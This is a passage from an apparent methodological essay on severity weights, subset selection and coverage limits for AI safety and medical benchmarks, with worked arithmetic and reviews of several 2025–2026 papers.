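The selector uses no severity weights either, and even modest ones could change which models it has to detect. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B count as the two high-risk models because they passed the fewest episodes, 71 and 78 of 120. Qwen2.5-3B passed 81, but it failed 21 of the 24 leakage episodes, while Llama failed 18. If a leakage failure counted three times as much as any other, Qwen2.5-3B would replace Llama among the lowest two. A weight of three is not extreme, since Jiang and colleagues call an outdated address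 a nuisance and a disclosure to another user serious.

Their average scores don't match these counts. They report average task success between 77.5% and 88.5%, but the passes they list by risk type add up to between 59% and 74% of episodes. Partial credit could explain the gap, since an episode's score is the share of its checks that the model passes. However, they also call the 77.5% a pass rate.

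In another test, Jiang and colleagues held out Qwen2.5-1.5B and chose the subset using only the other four models. The subset ranked those four perfectly and covered all five risk types, but 20 of its 24 episodes tested conflicting facts. That left one episode for each of the other risks, including leakage, where Qwen had failed 23 of 24 leakage episodes. Qwen averaged 81.2% on the subset and 77.5% on the full benchmark. Jiang and colleagues present this as a check of the concept and don't claim that the selector works on new models.

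## Can severity tiers and weights be trusted?

The case for testing more of the severe items assumes that someone can identify them. Evaluators who prefer to match category counts doubt this, with some reason, because severity weights depend on two separate judgments. People, or sometimes language models, sort failures into tiers, and then someone picks a number for each tier. Either step can go wrong even when the other is done well. Physicians may all agree that a lethal dose is worse than a missed follow-up visit without knowing whether it is ten or a thousand times worse.

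### How evaluators sort failures into tiers

One of the most careful recent attempts to rate severity is NOHARM, a medical benchmark from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists, plus ten variants of each. Each case lists actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

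Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but this is weak evidence of agreement on severity. They counted three ratings as agreeing if they fell within a three-point range, so 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm, with weights of 1, 8 and 24. Physicians who give those ratings agree that a doctor should take the action, but not on how harmful it would be to omit it. Agreement was 84% on a stricter measure, which allows at most one rater to differ, and only by one point. Ratings of 9, 9 and 8 still meet that measure, although two raters chose severe harm and one chose moderate.

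Wu and colleagues describe judgements of severe harm as inherently noisy, so they put an action in the severe tier only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops a tier, so an action that two physicians rated severe and one rated moderate gets a weight of 8 instead of 24. This is a sensible way to stop a few disputed ratings from dominating a score.

Labelling an item severe only when all raters agree is a poor rule for choosing a subset. In the made-up benchmark, suppose the evaluator tests all ten severe items, 45 moderate ones and 45 mild ones. A severe item wrongly labelled mild has only a 1-in-20 chance of being tested, while a mild item wrongly labelled severe adds just one test. An evaluator who samples by tier should probably treat an item as severe if any rater does, even if the score uses the unanimous label.

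NOHARM's main results on severe harm don't depend on the numerical weights. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The share was 37% for a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing. A benchmark that counts every refusal as a pass would give that adviser a perfect score, so a severity scale also needs to cover the harm of doing nothing.

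Security engineers can base severity tiers on a published standard. In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe 98 coding tasks based on real vulnerabilities at the technology company Alibaba. They labelled 34 as critical, 49 as high and 15 as medium, following the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Several security engineers reviewed each task independently.

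Another approach is to rank errors by what someone would do if they believed them. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) did this in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* for five language models' answers to 100 orthodontics questions. They put an invented treatment protocol in the top tier because it could change what happens to the patient. They put an invented dental bracket in the middle tier because it would waste a clinician's time and money, and an untraceable reference in the bottom tier. They devised the tiers themselves, without outside validation, and accept that a reader who cares more about traceable references would order them differently.

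Yu and colleagues found that only a few benchmarks had a principled basis for their severity levels, which they took from earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The others relied on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason. Yu and colleagues also warn against treating all disagreement between raters as noise. If demographic groups consistently disagree about how harmful a scenario is, an average rating hides whose values the benchmark reflects.

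### From tiers to numbers

Severity tiers rank failures but don't show how much worse one tier is than the next. Yu and colleagues want benchmark authors to state whether their levels are equally spaced, follow a power law or mark a catastrophic threshold.

Published schemes space their severity weights very differently. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis (He, 2026), uses 150 questions about UK building standards, weighted in equal steps of 3, 2 or 1 by the safety consequences of a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use 4, 2 and 1, doubling the weight at each step. NOHARM's weights are in the ratio 1:8:24, rising eightfold and then threefold.

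Severity weights don't necessarily come from the standard that defines the tiers. Under CVSS, a critical vulnerability scores at most 10 and a medium one at least 4, so a critical score is at most 2.5 times a medium one. The weight of 4 in SecCodeBench-V2 is a separate choice.

The table applies each scheme to the made-up benchmark of 900 mild, 90 moderate and 10 severe items. The last column shows how many severe items a subset of 100 drawn in proportion to weight would contain.

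| Scheme | Mild, moderate, severe | Severe items' share of weight | Severe items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 1, 2, 3 | 2.7% | about 3 of 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1, 2, 4 | 3.6% | about 4 of 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1, 8, 24 | 12.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Made-up benchmark | 1, 10, 100 | 35.7% | 10 of 10 |

Weights of 3 and 4 are too low to put every severe item in the subset. These weights come from He and from Chen and colleagues, who chose them for scoring, and severe items are far more common in their benchmarks than in the made-up one. But an evaluator who used either scheme to draw a subset would leave most of the severe tier untested.

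### Severity alone, or severity times likelihood

Severity weights don't account for how often harmful requests occur in real use. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once the evaluator includes this frequency.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, propose a weight that combines the two. In their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF), a scenario's weight is meant to reflect both how relevant it is to real deployments and how much a failure would cost. One natural way to combine them is to multiply, as Weyuker did for load tests. Let q_i be the share of real use that resembles item i, and s_i its severity:

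> expected harm per use = sum of q_i × s_i × (chance that the model fails item i)

However, when Qi and colleagues test actual models, they weight each scenario by severity alone, on a scale of 1 to 5. Their scenarios are synthetic and run in a closed test environment, so there is no traffic to count.

Even evaluators with traffic data have reasons to keep severity and frequency separate. Frequency varies between deployments much more than severity does. Questions about overdoses are rare in a coding assistant and routine on a poison-control line, but a wrong answer could be lethal in either. Attackers also look for prompts that ordinary users never send, so a prompt's absence from last year's logs is weak evidence that no one will send it.

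The estimates are also worst for the rarest requests. If an evaluator finds no request of some kind in 100,000 logged conversations, the true rate could still be about 1 in 33,000, which is 30 a day for a service with a million daily conversations. Multiplying severity by an observed frequency of zero would give the item no weight.

A failure does harm only if someone acts on it. Wu and colleagues caution that their harm rates describe answers to a selected set of cases and don't predict how often real patients would be hurt. A full estimate of patient harm would also have to include the chance that a doctor follows the bad advice, which varies by hospital.

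The simplest arrangement is to store severity and frequency in separate columns and multiply them only when reporting on a particular deployment. If the traffic changes, nobody has to rate the items again.

### How far weights can move a result

Whatever the weights mean, there is a limit to how much they can change a failure rate. Suppose a model fails f of N items. Let w̄_F be the average weight of the failed items and w̄ the average weight of all items:

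> plain failure rate = f / N
>
> weighted failure rate = (f × w̄_F) / (N × w̄)
>
> weighted rate / plain rate = w̄_F / w̄

The average weight of the failed items can't be higher than the largest weight in the benchmark, w_max, so:

> weighted rate / plain rate ≤ w_max / w̄

| Benchmark | Weights | Average weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, building standards | 1, 2, 3 | 2.56 | 1.17 |
| Qi and colleagues, 24-scenario pilot | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 1.48 |
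| Chen and colleagues, secure coding | 1, 2, 4 | 2.54 | 1.57 |
| Made-up benchmark | 1, 10, 100 | 2.80 | 36 |

The limit is low when the weights are close together or when many items have the top weight, and both are true of He's benchmark. Its average weight is 2.56 on a scale that stops at 3, so more than half of the items are in the top tier.

In He's study, weighting changed the error rate by only half a percentage point on average, which was within the margin of uncertainty. The weighted rate would have been only 17% higher than the unweighted rate if every error had been on a top-tier question, but 61% lower if every error had been on a bottom-tier one. The small change is therefore decent evidence that errors weren't concentrated on trivial questions, but little evidence about whether they were concentrated on serious ones.

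In Qi and colleagues' pilot, the agent broke the rules in 4 of 24 scenarios, a plain rate of 16.7% and a weighted rate of 21.0%. After the researchers added two safeguards, one violation remained, with the maximum weight of 5. The plain rate fell to 4.2% and the weighted rate to 6.2%. The weighted rate was then 1.48 times the plain rate, the highest ratio possible with these weights.

Severity weights barely affected the ranking in Qi and colleagues' larger test, which covered 13 models and 100 scenarios. They publish each model's violation rate for five kinds of scenario, which can be converted back into counts. The weighted rate is 1.2 to 1.3 times the plain rate for every model. Compared with a ranking by plain counts, weighting reverses the order within two pairs of adjacent models and breaks one tie.

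In the made-up benchmark, a model's weighted rate can be 36 times its plain rate only if every item it fails is severe, so it can fail at most 1% of all items. The worst case for a model that fails 100 items is failing every severe and moderate one, which gives a weighted rate of 68%, or 6.8 times its plain rate of 10%. Severity weights therefore matter most for models that rarely fail, and the developers of these safer models have the most reason to argue about them.

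### Whether stable rankings show that weights are right

Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1:8:24 for mild, moderate and severe harm by grid search. They ranked the models under many combinations of weights and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with those one step away on the grid. Tau is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs whose order is reversed. They took the lowest weights that reached 0.95, where switching to a neighbouring scheme reverses only about 2.5% of pairs.

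This is a good way to avoid a leaderboard that changes with every small adjustment, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Suppose that in the made-up benchmark, model A fails 10 mild and 2 severe items, while model B fails 90 mild, 9 moderate and 1 severe. With a severe weight of w:

> failed weight of A = 10 + 2w
>
> failed weight of B = 90 + 90 + w = 180 + w

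A and B have equal scores when the severe weight, w, is 170. With a weight of 100, A is safer, scoring 210 to B's 280. With a weight of 1,000, B is safer, scoring 1,180 to A's 2,010. Changing either weight by 20% leaves its ranking the same, so both rankings would look stable in a grid search over that range, even though they contradict each other.

The result of a grid search also depends on which models are included. Wu and colleagues might have arrived at different weights with other models, even though a missed diagnosis would have been just as harmful.

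A ranking can also stay stable while a quantity people act on changes a lot. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares several ways of scoring confidence in the answers AI models give to questions about medical images. A hospital would accept an answer without review if its confidence score was above some threshold. The paper measures what share of answers the hospital could accept if at most 20% of the accepted answers were allowed to be wrong.

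A side analysis sorted 41 question types into three tiers of harm and tried weights of 1, 1, 1, then 1, 2, 4, then 1, 3, 9. The weights applied to both the share of answers accepted and the error rate. The ranking of the confidence methods hardly changed, but on the SLAKE dataset the steepest weights cut the usable share roughly in half for every method. For the best method, it fell from 34.6% with equal weights to 24.6% with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 19.9% with weights of 1, 3, 9. On the GMAI-MMBench dataset, the best method's share rose slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4%.

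The reason is that the models were worse at high-harm questions in SLAKE and better at them in GMAI-MMBench:

| Dataset | Accuracy, low harm | Accuracy, moderate harm | Accuracy, high harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 79.3% | 59.4% | 43.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 38.1% | 44.6% | 50.4% |

The overall error rate changed much less than the usable share. Given the number of SLAKE answers in each tier, the steepest weights raise the models' error rate from 39% to about 46%. The usable share falls further because few high-harm answers had enough confidence to be accepted, and steeper weights make those unaccepted answers a larger part of the workload. A developer who checked only the ranking, or only the average error, would conclude that the weights hardly matter, even though a hospital would have to review many more answers.

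These figures are based on the threshold that worked best in hindsight, so a real hospital would do worse. A language model drafted the severity tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician validated them.

### Using the order without the numbers

Some researchers would avoid exact weights. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary. They cite a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, often disagree on how severe an incident is. They propose a measure that needs only the order of the severity levels, and report that its ranking of harm types stays stable when the annotations are noisy.

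However, it is hard to turn an order into a single score without assuming distances between levels. Vei and colleagues note that, on ranked data, their measure is a linear transformation of an existing one that averages ranks. Averaging ranks treats every step between levels as equal, which is the same as using weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. He's scheme, the flattest in the first table, uses these weights.

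An evaluator can avoid assuming any distances by accepting that some comparisons have no answer. Let w_1, w_2 and w_3 be the weights for mild, moderate and severe items. A model's failed weight can be written as:

> w_1 × (all failures) + (w_2 − w_1) × (moderate and severe failures) + (w_3 − w_2) × (severe failures)

If the weights rise with severity, none of the three multipliers is negative. So if one model has no more failures than another on any of the three counts, it is at least as safe under all such weights. This test can't rank models A and B, because A has fewer failures overall (12 against 100) and fewer that are moderate or severe (2 against 10), but more that are severe (2 against 1). Anyone who ranks one above the other is relying on particular weights and should state them.

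### Reporting each tier separately

An alternative to a weighted score is to publish a failure rate for each tier, and Allaf and Ozcan's results support this. They found hallucinations, meaning unsupported claims or references, in 89.8% of the 500 answers, but only 13.0% of the answers had one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest had problems such as untraceable references. The five models' overall rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their top-tier rates ranged only from 10% to 16%. A buyer who compared overall rates would mostly be comparing how well the models cite their sources.

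An evaluator can set a maximum failure rate for the severe tier without choosing any weights, reject any model that exceeds it, and compare the remaining models on the other tiers. In the made-up benchmark, a maximum of 10% would reject the model that fails all ten severe items, even though its plain failure rate is 1%.

Qi and colleagues take a similar position on the five properties they measure, which include safety and robustness to attacks. They combine these into a single score only for a specific deployment, based on its priorities. Of their 13 models, GLM-5 had the lowest severity-weighted failure rate, but it resisted 90% of the attacks in the robustness scenarios, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted all of them. A company worried mainly about malicious documents might reasonably prefer Llama. A paper can publish both separate rates and a weighted score, as Chen and colleagues do.

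The main drawback of reporting tiers separately is that each tier has few items. With ten severe items, a single failure moves the severe tier's rate by 10 percentage points, so any maximum failure rate below 10% allows no failures. A confidence bound for such a small tier will also be wide. A subset that matches the tiers by count has only one severe item, so the severe tier's failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. Evaluators who want to report tiers separately therefore have to test more of the severe items, even if they reject severity weights.

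Related items make the problem worse. NOHARM's 1,100 items come in groups of 11 versions of one case, and results within a group correlate at 0.5 to 0.85. By Kish's formula for groups, the full set is equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent items, even before it is divided into tiers. Allaf and Ozcan found that the models tended to make their clinically serious errors on the same questions, so few questions separated the models. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they couldn't distinguish any two models in the top tier.

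The other drawback is that separate rates often don't produce a ranking. A hospital choosing between five models would learn that they are about equally likely to make a serious error and would still have to choose one.

Separate reporting also depends on judgements about severity. CVSS rates a vulnerability scoring 9.0 as critical and one scoring 8.9 as high, so a limit on critical failures would apply only to the first. The sevenfold difference between Allaf and Ozcan's two headline rates depends on their decision to put untraceable references in the bottom tier. Someone also has to choose the limit, and choosing 5% for severe failures over 2% or 10% is no easier to justify than choosing a weight of 100 over 30 or 1,000, although a hospital board might find the limit easier to discuss.

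### What would settle the dispute

A severity weight needs more evidence when it is used to calculate a published score than when it is used to choose which items to test, because the score depends on the weight's exact value. To choose items, an evaluator has to know which ones are severe and that those matter enough to test them all. Beyond that, a wrong weight only makes the sample less efficient, because design weights correct for how the items were drawn. Someone who rejects the weight of 100 can therefore still accept a subset drawn with it.

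The best evidence for scores would be a comparison with actual harm. Security researchers could add up the losses from past vulnerabilities and check whether critical ones cost about four times as much as medium ones. Medical researchers could follow patients after their doctors made omissions that a panel had rated mild, moderate or severe, and compare how many in each group were hospitalized. If the ratios were similar across hospitals and years, say within a factor of two or three, weights based on them would belong in the headline score. If a severe omission did 20 times the harm of a mild one in one hospital and 2,000 times in another, no single weight would suit both, and it would be better to keep the tiers separate.

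Such studies would be difficult. The worst harms are rare, so most of the data would concern mild ones. People are also more likely to report some incidents than others. Vei and colleagues cite disagreement among incident curators, which shows that even past harm can be hard to rate.

In the meantime, evaluators could run simpler checks. They could have a second panel rate the same items without seeing the original labels, then count how many of the items first labeled severe are rated severe again. They could also ask raters how many mild failures they would accept to prevent one severe failure. Someone who says that ten mild failures equal one moderate failure, and ten moderate failures equal one severe one, should also say that a hundred mild failures equal one severe one. If most raters say twenty, their answers can't justify weighting a severe failure 100 times as heavily as a mild one.

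## How to check how much weighted risk a subset covers

Evaluators who agree on every severity weight can still disagree about what a subset must cover before its result supports a safety claim. Even with matching category counts, known selection probabilities and a close fit to earlier models' scores, a reader may not know how much of the severity weight went untested.

### Four checks before the run

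1. Tabulate the subset's count share and weight share, by severity tier and by category.
2. List the untested items, heaviest first.
3. Repeat the draw many times and report the spread of weight shares.
4. Recalculate the weight shares under other severity weights.

The table applies the first check to three subsets of the made-up benchmark. Two could result from a topic-matched draw, and the third is the severity-based subset that includes every severe item.

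| | Topic-matched, no severe item | Topic-matched, one severe item | Chosen by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild items tested, of 900 | 91 | 90 | 45 |
| Moderate items tested, of 90 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Severe items tested, of 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Count share | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight share | 6.5% | 10% | 53% |
| Lowest weight share in any topic | 3.6% | 6.8% | 52% |

The subset with one severe item contains 10% of the items and 10% of the weight in each tier, but its coverage varies by topic. It contains 39% of the weight in the topic that supplied the severe item and 6.8% in each of the other nine. If the severe item is about fraud, the subset provides no evidence on severe medical failures, so the evaluator needs a row for each tier within each topic as well as the totals.

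For the same subset, the list of untested items begins with nine severe ones, which hold 32% of the benchmark's weight. If the evaluator swapped each one in for a mild item on the same topic, the subset's share of the weight would rise from 10% to 42% and the topic counts would not change. It is best to decide before the draw to include every severe item, which makes them a take-all stratum. The evaluator has to build the list from the original benchmark and mark each item that would not run.

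Repeating the draw shows how much of the weight a subset usually holds. About 95% of topic-matched draws hold between 5% and 18% of the weight. The severity-based subset holds 53% every time, because the number of items from each tier is fixed. A computer can make ten thousand draws in seconds, since the check doesn't require running a model.

An evaluator who redraws a subset until it includes a severe item needs to adjust the design weights. Redrawing this way raises each severe item's chance of selection from 10% to about 15%, which lowers its design weight from 10 to 6.5. An evaluator who keeps using 10 will overestimate severe failures.

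For the last check, these are the weight shares under four sets of weights for mild, moderate and severe items:

| Weights | Topic-matched, no severe item | Topic-matched, one severe item | Chosen by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 9.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 1, 8, 24 | 8.8% | 10% | 35% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 6.5% | 10% | 53% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 1.5% | 10% | 89% |

A stable share isn't necessarily a good one. The middle column never moves, and that subset still tests one severe item out of ten.

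The evaluator can also set limits on the weight share for weights that aren't in the table. The severity-based subset includes 10% of all items, 55% of the items that are moderate or worse, and 100% of the severe items. As long as the weights rise with severity, the weight share is a weighted average of those three percentages, so it can't fall below 10%. For the draw with no severe item, the percentages are 10%, 9% and 0%, so its weight share can't rise above 10%. If the evaluator publishes the three percentages, readers who reject all the weights in the table can calculate the share with their own.

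### A limit that holds for any subset

After the run, the weight share limits what the result can mean. Let C be the subset's weight share and r the weighted failure rate within the subset, without design weights. The failures in the subset then account for a share C × r of the benchmark's weight. The untested items hold the remaining 1 − C, and the model might pass all of them or fail all of them:

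> C × r ≤ weighted failure rate on the full benchmark ≤ C × r + 1 − C

If the model fails no items in the subset, the upper limit on its weighted risk is 1 − C, where C is the subset's share of the total weight. The limit is 90% when C is 10%, and 47% when C is 53%.

The gap between the two limits is 1 − C, however the model performs. In the earlier example of 60 mild, 30 moderate and 10 severe items, the model failed items carrying 236 of the subset's 1,360 units of weight, so the full rate must lie between 8.4% and 59.9%. The estimate with design weights was 13.6%, which is much more informative than that range but depends on the random draw.

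This limit doesn't depend on random selection or on any assumption about which items the model fails, so it also applies to hand-picked items. GAO applies the same reasoning to the amounts its auditors leave untested. If a subset was chosen using past models' results, a reader who doubts that the new model resembles the old ones has no other limit to use. A hundred items that include no severe ones hold at most 33% of the weight, so the weighted failure rate could still be about 67% even if the model passed them all.

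To guarantee a weighted failure rate of 5% or less, an evaluator would have to test items that carry 95% of the weight, which takes at least 860 of the 1,000 items. No subset of 100 items can bring the limit on that rate below 32%.

### Limits that depend on a random draw

A random draw allows a much lower limit, but with a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a model passes every item in a topic-matched random draw of 100 from a benchmark of 1,000. A model that fails 28 of the 1,000 items, spread evenly over the topics, would pass every item in about 5% of such draws, and one that fails 29 would do so less often. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 2.8% of the items.

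Those 28 items could be the heaviest ones. Ten severe and 18 moderate items weigh 1,180 in total, so the weighted failure rate could be 42%. If the draw included one severe item and the model passed it, the worst case is nine severe and 19 moderate items, or 39%. The subset therefore provides almost no evidence about the weighted failure rate, even though it supports a limit near 3% on the ordinary rate.

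Now suppose the evaluator makes 100 separate draws, each time picking an item with probability proportional to its severity weight and allowing repeats. The chance that a draw lands on an item the model fails is the failed weight divided by the total weight, which is the weighted failure rate itself. Call it R:

> chance of no failures in 100 draws = (1 − R)^100

This chance is below 5% whenever R is above 2.95%. If the model fails none of the drawn items, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the weighted failure rate is at most about 3%. This holds whichever items in the full set the model fails, and the failures don't have to be independent, because only the draw is random. One failing draw raises the limit to about 4.7%.

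Each severe item is drawn between three and four times on average, and the 100 draws include only about 68 different items. The evaluator can run each item once and reuse the result, so the method takes only about 68 runs. When applying the formula, the evaluator has to count draws rather than items, so a severe item that was drawn four times and fails counts as four failures.

The severity-based subset does slightly better without repeats. It contains every severe item, so a clean result rules out severe failures on the benchmark. Each mild item has only a 1-in-20 chance of selection, so a model could plausibly fail up to 56 mild items, which together hold 2% of the weight, and still get a clean result.

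| No failures in 100 items | Guaranteed limit on weighted rate | 95% limit on item failure rate | 95% limit on weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-matched, no severe item | 94% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Topic-matched, one severe item | 90% | 2.8% | 39% |
| Chosen by severity | 47% | 5.6% | 2.0% |

An evaluator who wants to claim a low weighted failure rate from a small subset has to show the items' chances of selection as well as the subset's share of the weight. The weight share alone gives an upper limit of at least 47% on that rate for every subset in the table. Known chances of selection aren't enough either, since both topic-matched draws had them and still allow rates around 40%.

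These limits also assume that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, the 3% limit from 100 weighted draws becomes 3.7%.

### What counts as covered

The weight share counts an item as covered once the model has answered it. Two papers from September 2026 use similar formulas with different units, and the choice of unit greatly changes the result.

Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, measure coverage over rules for the system's behaviour. Experts write down broad requirements. For a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak, one requirement is not to increase the risk of transmission. The experts then break each requirement into acceptance criteria specific enough to check against a single response, such as asking about vaccination status when the user hasn't mentioned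 it. Each criterion's weight reflects the consequences of breaking it.

The evaluator runs test prompts tied to these criteria, and an expert records the chatbot's result on each criterion as pass, fail, or inconclusive.

> coverage = weight of criteria with a recorded outcome / weight of all applicable criteria

Hollek and colleagues report coverage next to the pass and fail rates and never combine them, because a merged score could hide that a system passed everything but was tested on only a small part of the list. They also warn against comparing coverage between evaluations with different lists of criteria, because an evaluator could raise the figure by deleting the criteria that are hard to test.

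Their hypothetical measles example ends with 62% coverage. The chatbot passes 71% of the covered criteria and fails 22%, and the other 7% are undecided. Coverage is weighted but the pass and fail rates aren't, so the failed 22% could hold far more or far less than 22% of the covered weight. If failed and undecided criteria weigh as much on average as passed ones, the chatbot fails criteria with between 14% and 56% of the total weight. The 56% assumes it fails everything undecided or untested.

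A criterion counts as covered after a single test prompt, so coverage can overstate how much of the risk was tested. Suppose each combination of topic and tier in the made-up benchmark is one criterion that carries the weight of all its items. The topic-matched draw with one severe item then covers 20 of the 30 criteria and 65% of the weight, although the items it tests carry only 10% of the weight. Hollek and colleagues ask the expert to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, but a criterion still counts as covered if its outcome is "cannot be determined". A reader therefore also needs to know how many prompts tested each criterion. The planning example from Hollek and colleagues gives 200 of 300 prompts to the criteria with the highest weights.

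*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper with no new data, sets a stricter standard. It divides a security review into obligations, each a property that someone has to establish about the system. An obligation is satisfied only by a proof under stated assumptions, and an inconclusive test changes nothing. The weight of the actual violations can't exceed the weight of the unproved obligations, which is the same guaranteed limit as before but based on proofs instead of passes.

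The paper also has a formula for repeated attempts. Let p_j be the chance that one attempt correctly resolves obligation j, w_j its weight and W the total weight. If the attempts are independent, the expected coverage after n of them is:

> C_n = (1 / W) × sum of w_j × (1 − (1 − p_j)^n)

Suppose each item in the made-up benchmark is an obligation, and on each attempt an automated reviewer has a 90% chance of resolving a mild or moderate one but only a 30% chance of resolving a severe one. After one attempt at each item, it has resolved on average 89% of the items but only 69% of the weight. After three attempts, it has resolved on average 88% of the weight. If the reviewer cannot resolve severe items, it never resolves more than 64% of the weight.

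The evaluator can't always tell an obligation that is hard to resolve from one that is impossible. An obligation with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being resolved per attempt is still open after 20 attempts 98% of the time, so it looks much like an impossible one. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* includes a proof that no fixed number of attempts is enough to always tell the two apart.

The same arithmetic applies to models whose answers vary from run to run. If a model recommends a lethal dose in 10% of its answers to a prompt, an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. At 2%, the evaluator needs 149 runs. All the limits above treat each item as one the model always passes or always fails, so a single pass on a severe item is weaker evidence than those limits imply. Extra runs are probably most useful on the severe items, of which there are only ten.

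Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose 1% of answers are failures, and an automated judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the safe answers. Then fewer than half of the answers it flags are real failures. A person should check the flagged severe items, because one false alarm among them adds 3.6 percentage points to the weighted failure rate even when the whole tier is tested.

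*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* also warns that a coverage percentage needs a known total. A team searching for unknown vulnerabilities can count the ones it finds, but it can't say what fraction of all vulnerabilities they represent. The paper adds that severity weights alone don't measure risk, partly because harmful events can overlap.

### Risks that the benchmark leaves out

A subset can cover 100% of a benchmark's weight and still miss dangers that nobody wrote an item for. NIST, the US standards agency, summarized work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) in its February 2026 *New Report*. The summary distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the benchmark's questions are only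 a selection from that universe. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

If a model passes all ten severe items, its severe failure rate on the benchmark is exactly 0%, with no sampling error, but its failure rate on similar prompts could be much higher. If the ten items are a random sample of all such prompts, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 26%. If they are two scenarios in five wordings each, and the wordings always give the same result, the limit is 78%.

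Even the wider universe contains only questions similar to the benchmark's. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, try to measure what lies outside the available examples. They divide everything that a deployed system may meet into states. P(x) is the chance that it meets state x, and N(x) is the number of examples of that state in a sample of n. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of the states with fewer than τ examples:

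> blind-spot mass = sum of P(x) over all states with N(x) < τ
>
> risk-weighted blind-spot mass = sum of P(x) × w(x) over the same states

Here w(x) is a weight for the consequences of an error in state x. When τ is 1, blind-spot mass is the chance of meeting something with no examples at all. A method published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, and known as Good–Turing estimation, gives an estimate of it:

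> estimated unseen probability = number of states seen exactly once / n

Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 logged conversations by kind of request, and 120 kinds appear only once. If any of those 120 conversations had come last, its kind would not have appeared in the 999 before it. They make up 12% of the log, so the next conversation has about a 12% chance of being a kind that isn't in the log.

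The evaluator can weight this estimate by severity, dividing the total weight of the kinds seen once by the total weight of the log. Suppose three of the 120 are severe, with a weight of 100 each, and the others have a weight of 1, for a total of 417. If the log has five severe conversations in all, its total weight is 1,495. The unseen kinds would then make up about 28% of the severity weight in real use, compared with 12% of the conversations. The 28% figure is very rough because it depends almost entirely on three conversations.

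The estimate has to come from a log of real use, because the Good–Turing argument requires a random sample and people choose a benchmark's items on purpose. The evaluator can also use the log to find known gaps, which are kinds of request that appear in the log but have few or no items in the benchmark. Neither calculation helps much in estimating the risk from attackers who haven't tried anything yet.

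The evidence for blind-spot mass as a general measure is thin. Pal and colleagues tested it on two datasets of motion recordings from wearable sensors, one with 1,674 short recordings and the other with 1,533 from two people, and on a third dataset of 275 hospital admissions. When they required five examples per state, blind-spot mass was about 95% for both the first motion dataset and the admissions. They present this match as a sign that the problem is general.

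However, the result depends on how finely the states are divided. In the second motion dataset, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and blind-spot mass rose although the data hadn't changed. With fine enough states, every example is unique and blind-spot mass is 100% for any τ above 1. Among the 275 admissions, a figure of 95% means only about 14 had a diagnosis code that appeared at least five times. A sample that small, with codes that specific, would give a high figure almost anywhere.

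Pal and colleagues also didn't use the Good–Turing estimate for these results. They used each state's share of the sample as its probability, so states missing from the sample got a probability of zero. Their figures therefore cover states with few examples but not states with none. The risk weights appear only in an illustration, where a fall has a weight of 1 and walking 0.2.

For a benchmark, the simplest remedy is often to claim less. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents the BenchRisk project, reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 ways to reduce the danger. Comprehensiveness was among the weakest of the five qualities scored, with no benchmark getting more than 59 out of 100. Sixteen of the 26 had done nothing about the problem of defining a task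 too broadly for any set of prompts to cover reasonably well.

McGregor and colleagues point out that any benchmark could score highly on comprehensiveness if its stated scope were limited to what its prompts cover. Their scores depend on expert judgement, and five reviewers who separately scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. Scope is easier to check than the scores, because anyone can compare a benchmark's title with its list of items. The claims made for a subset should also match its items, so if it has no severe fraud items, its report shouldn't claim anything about severe fraud.

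### What a report should disclose

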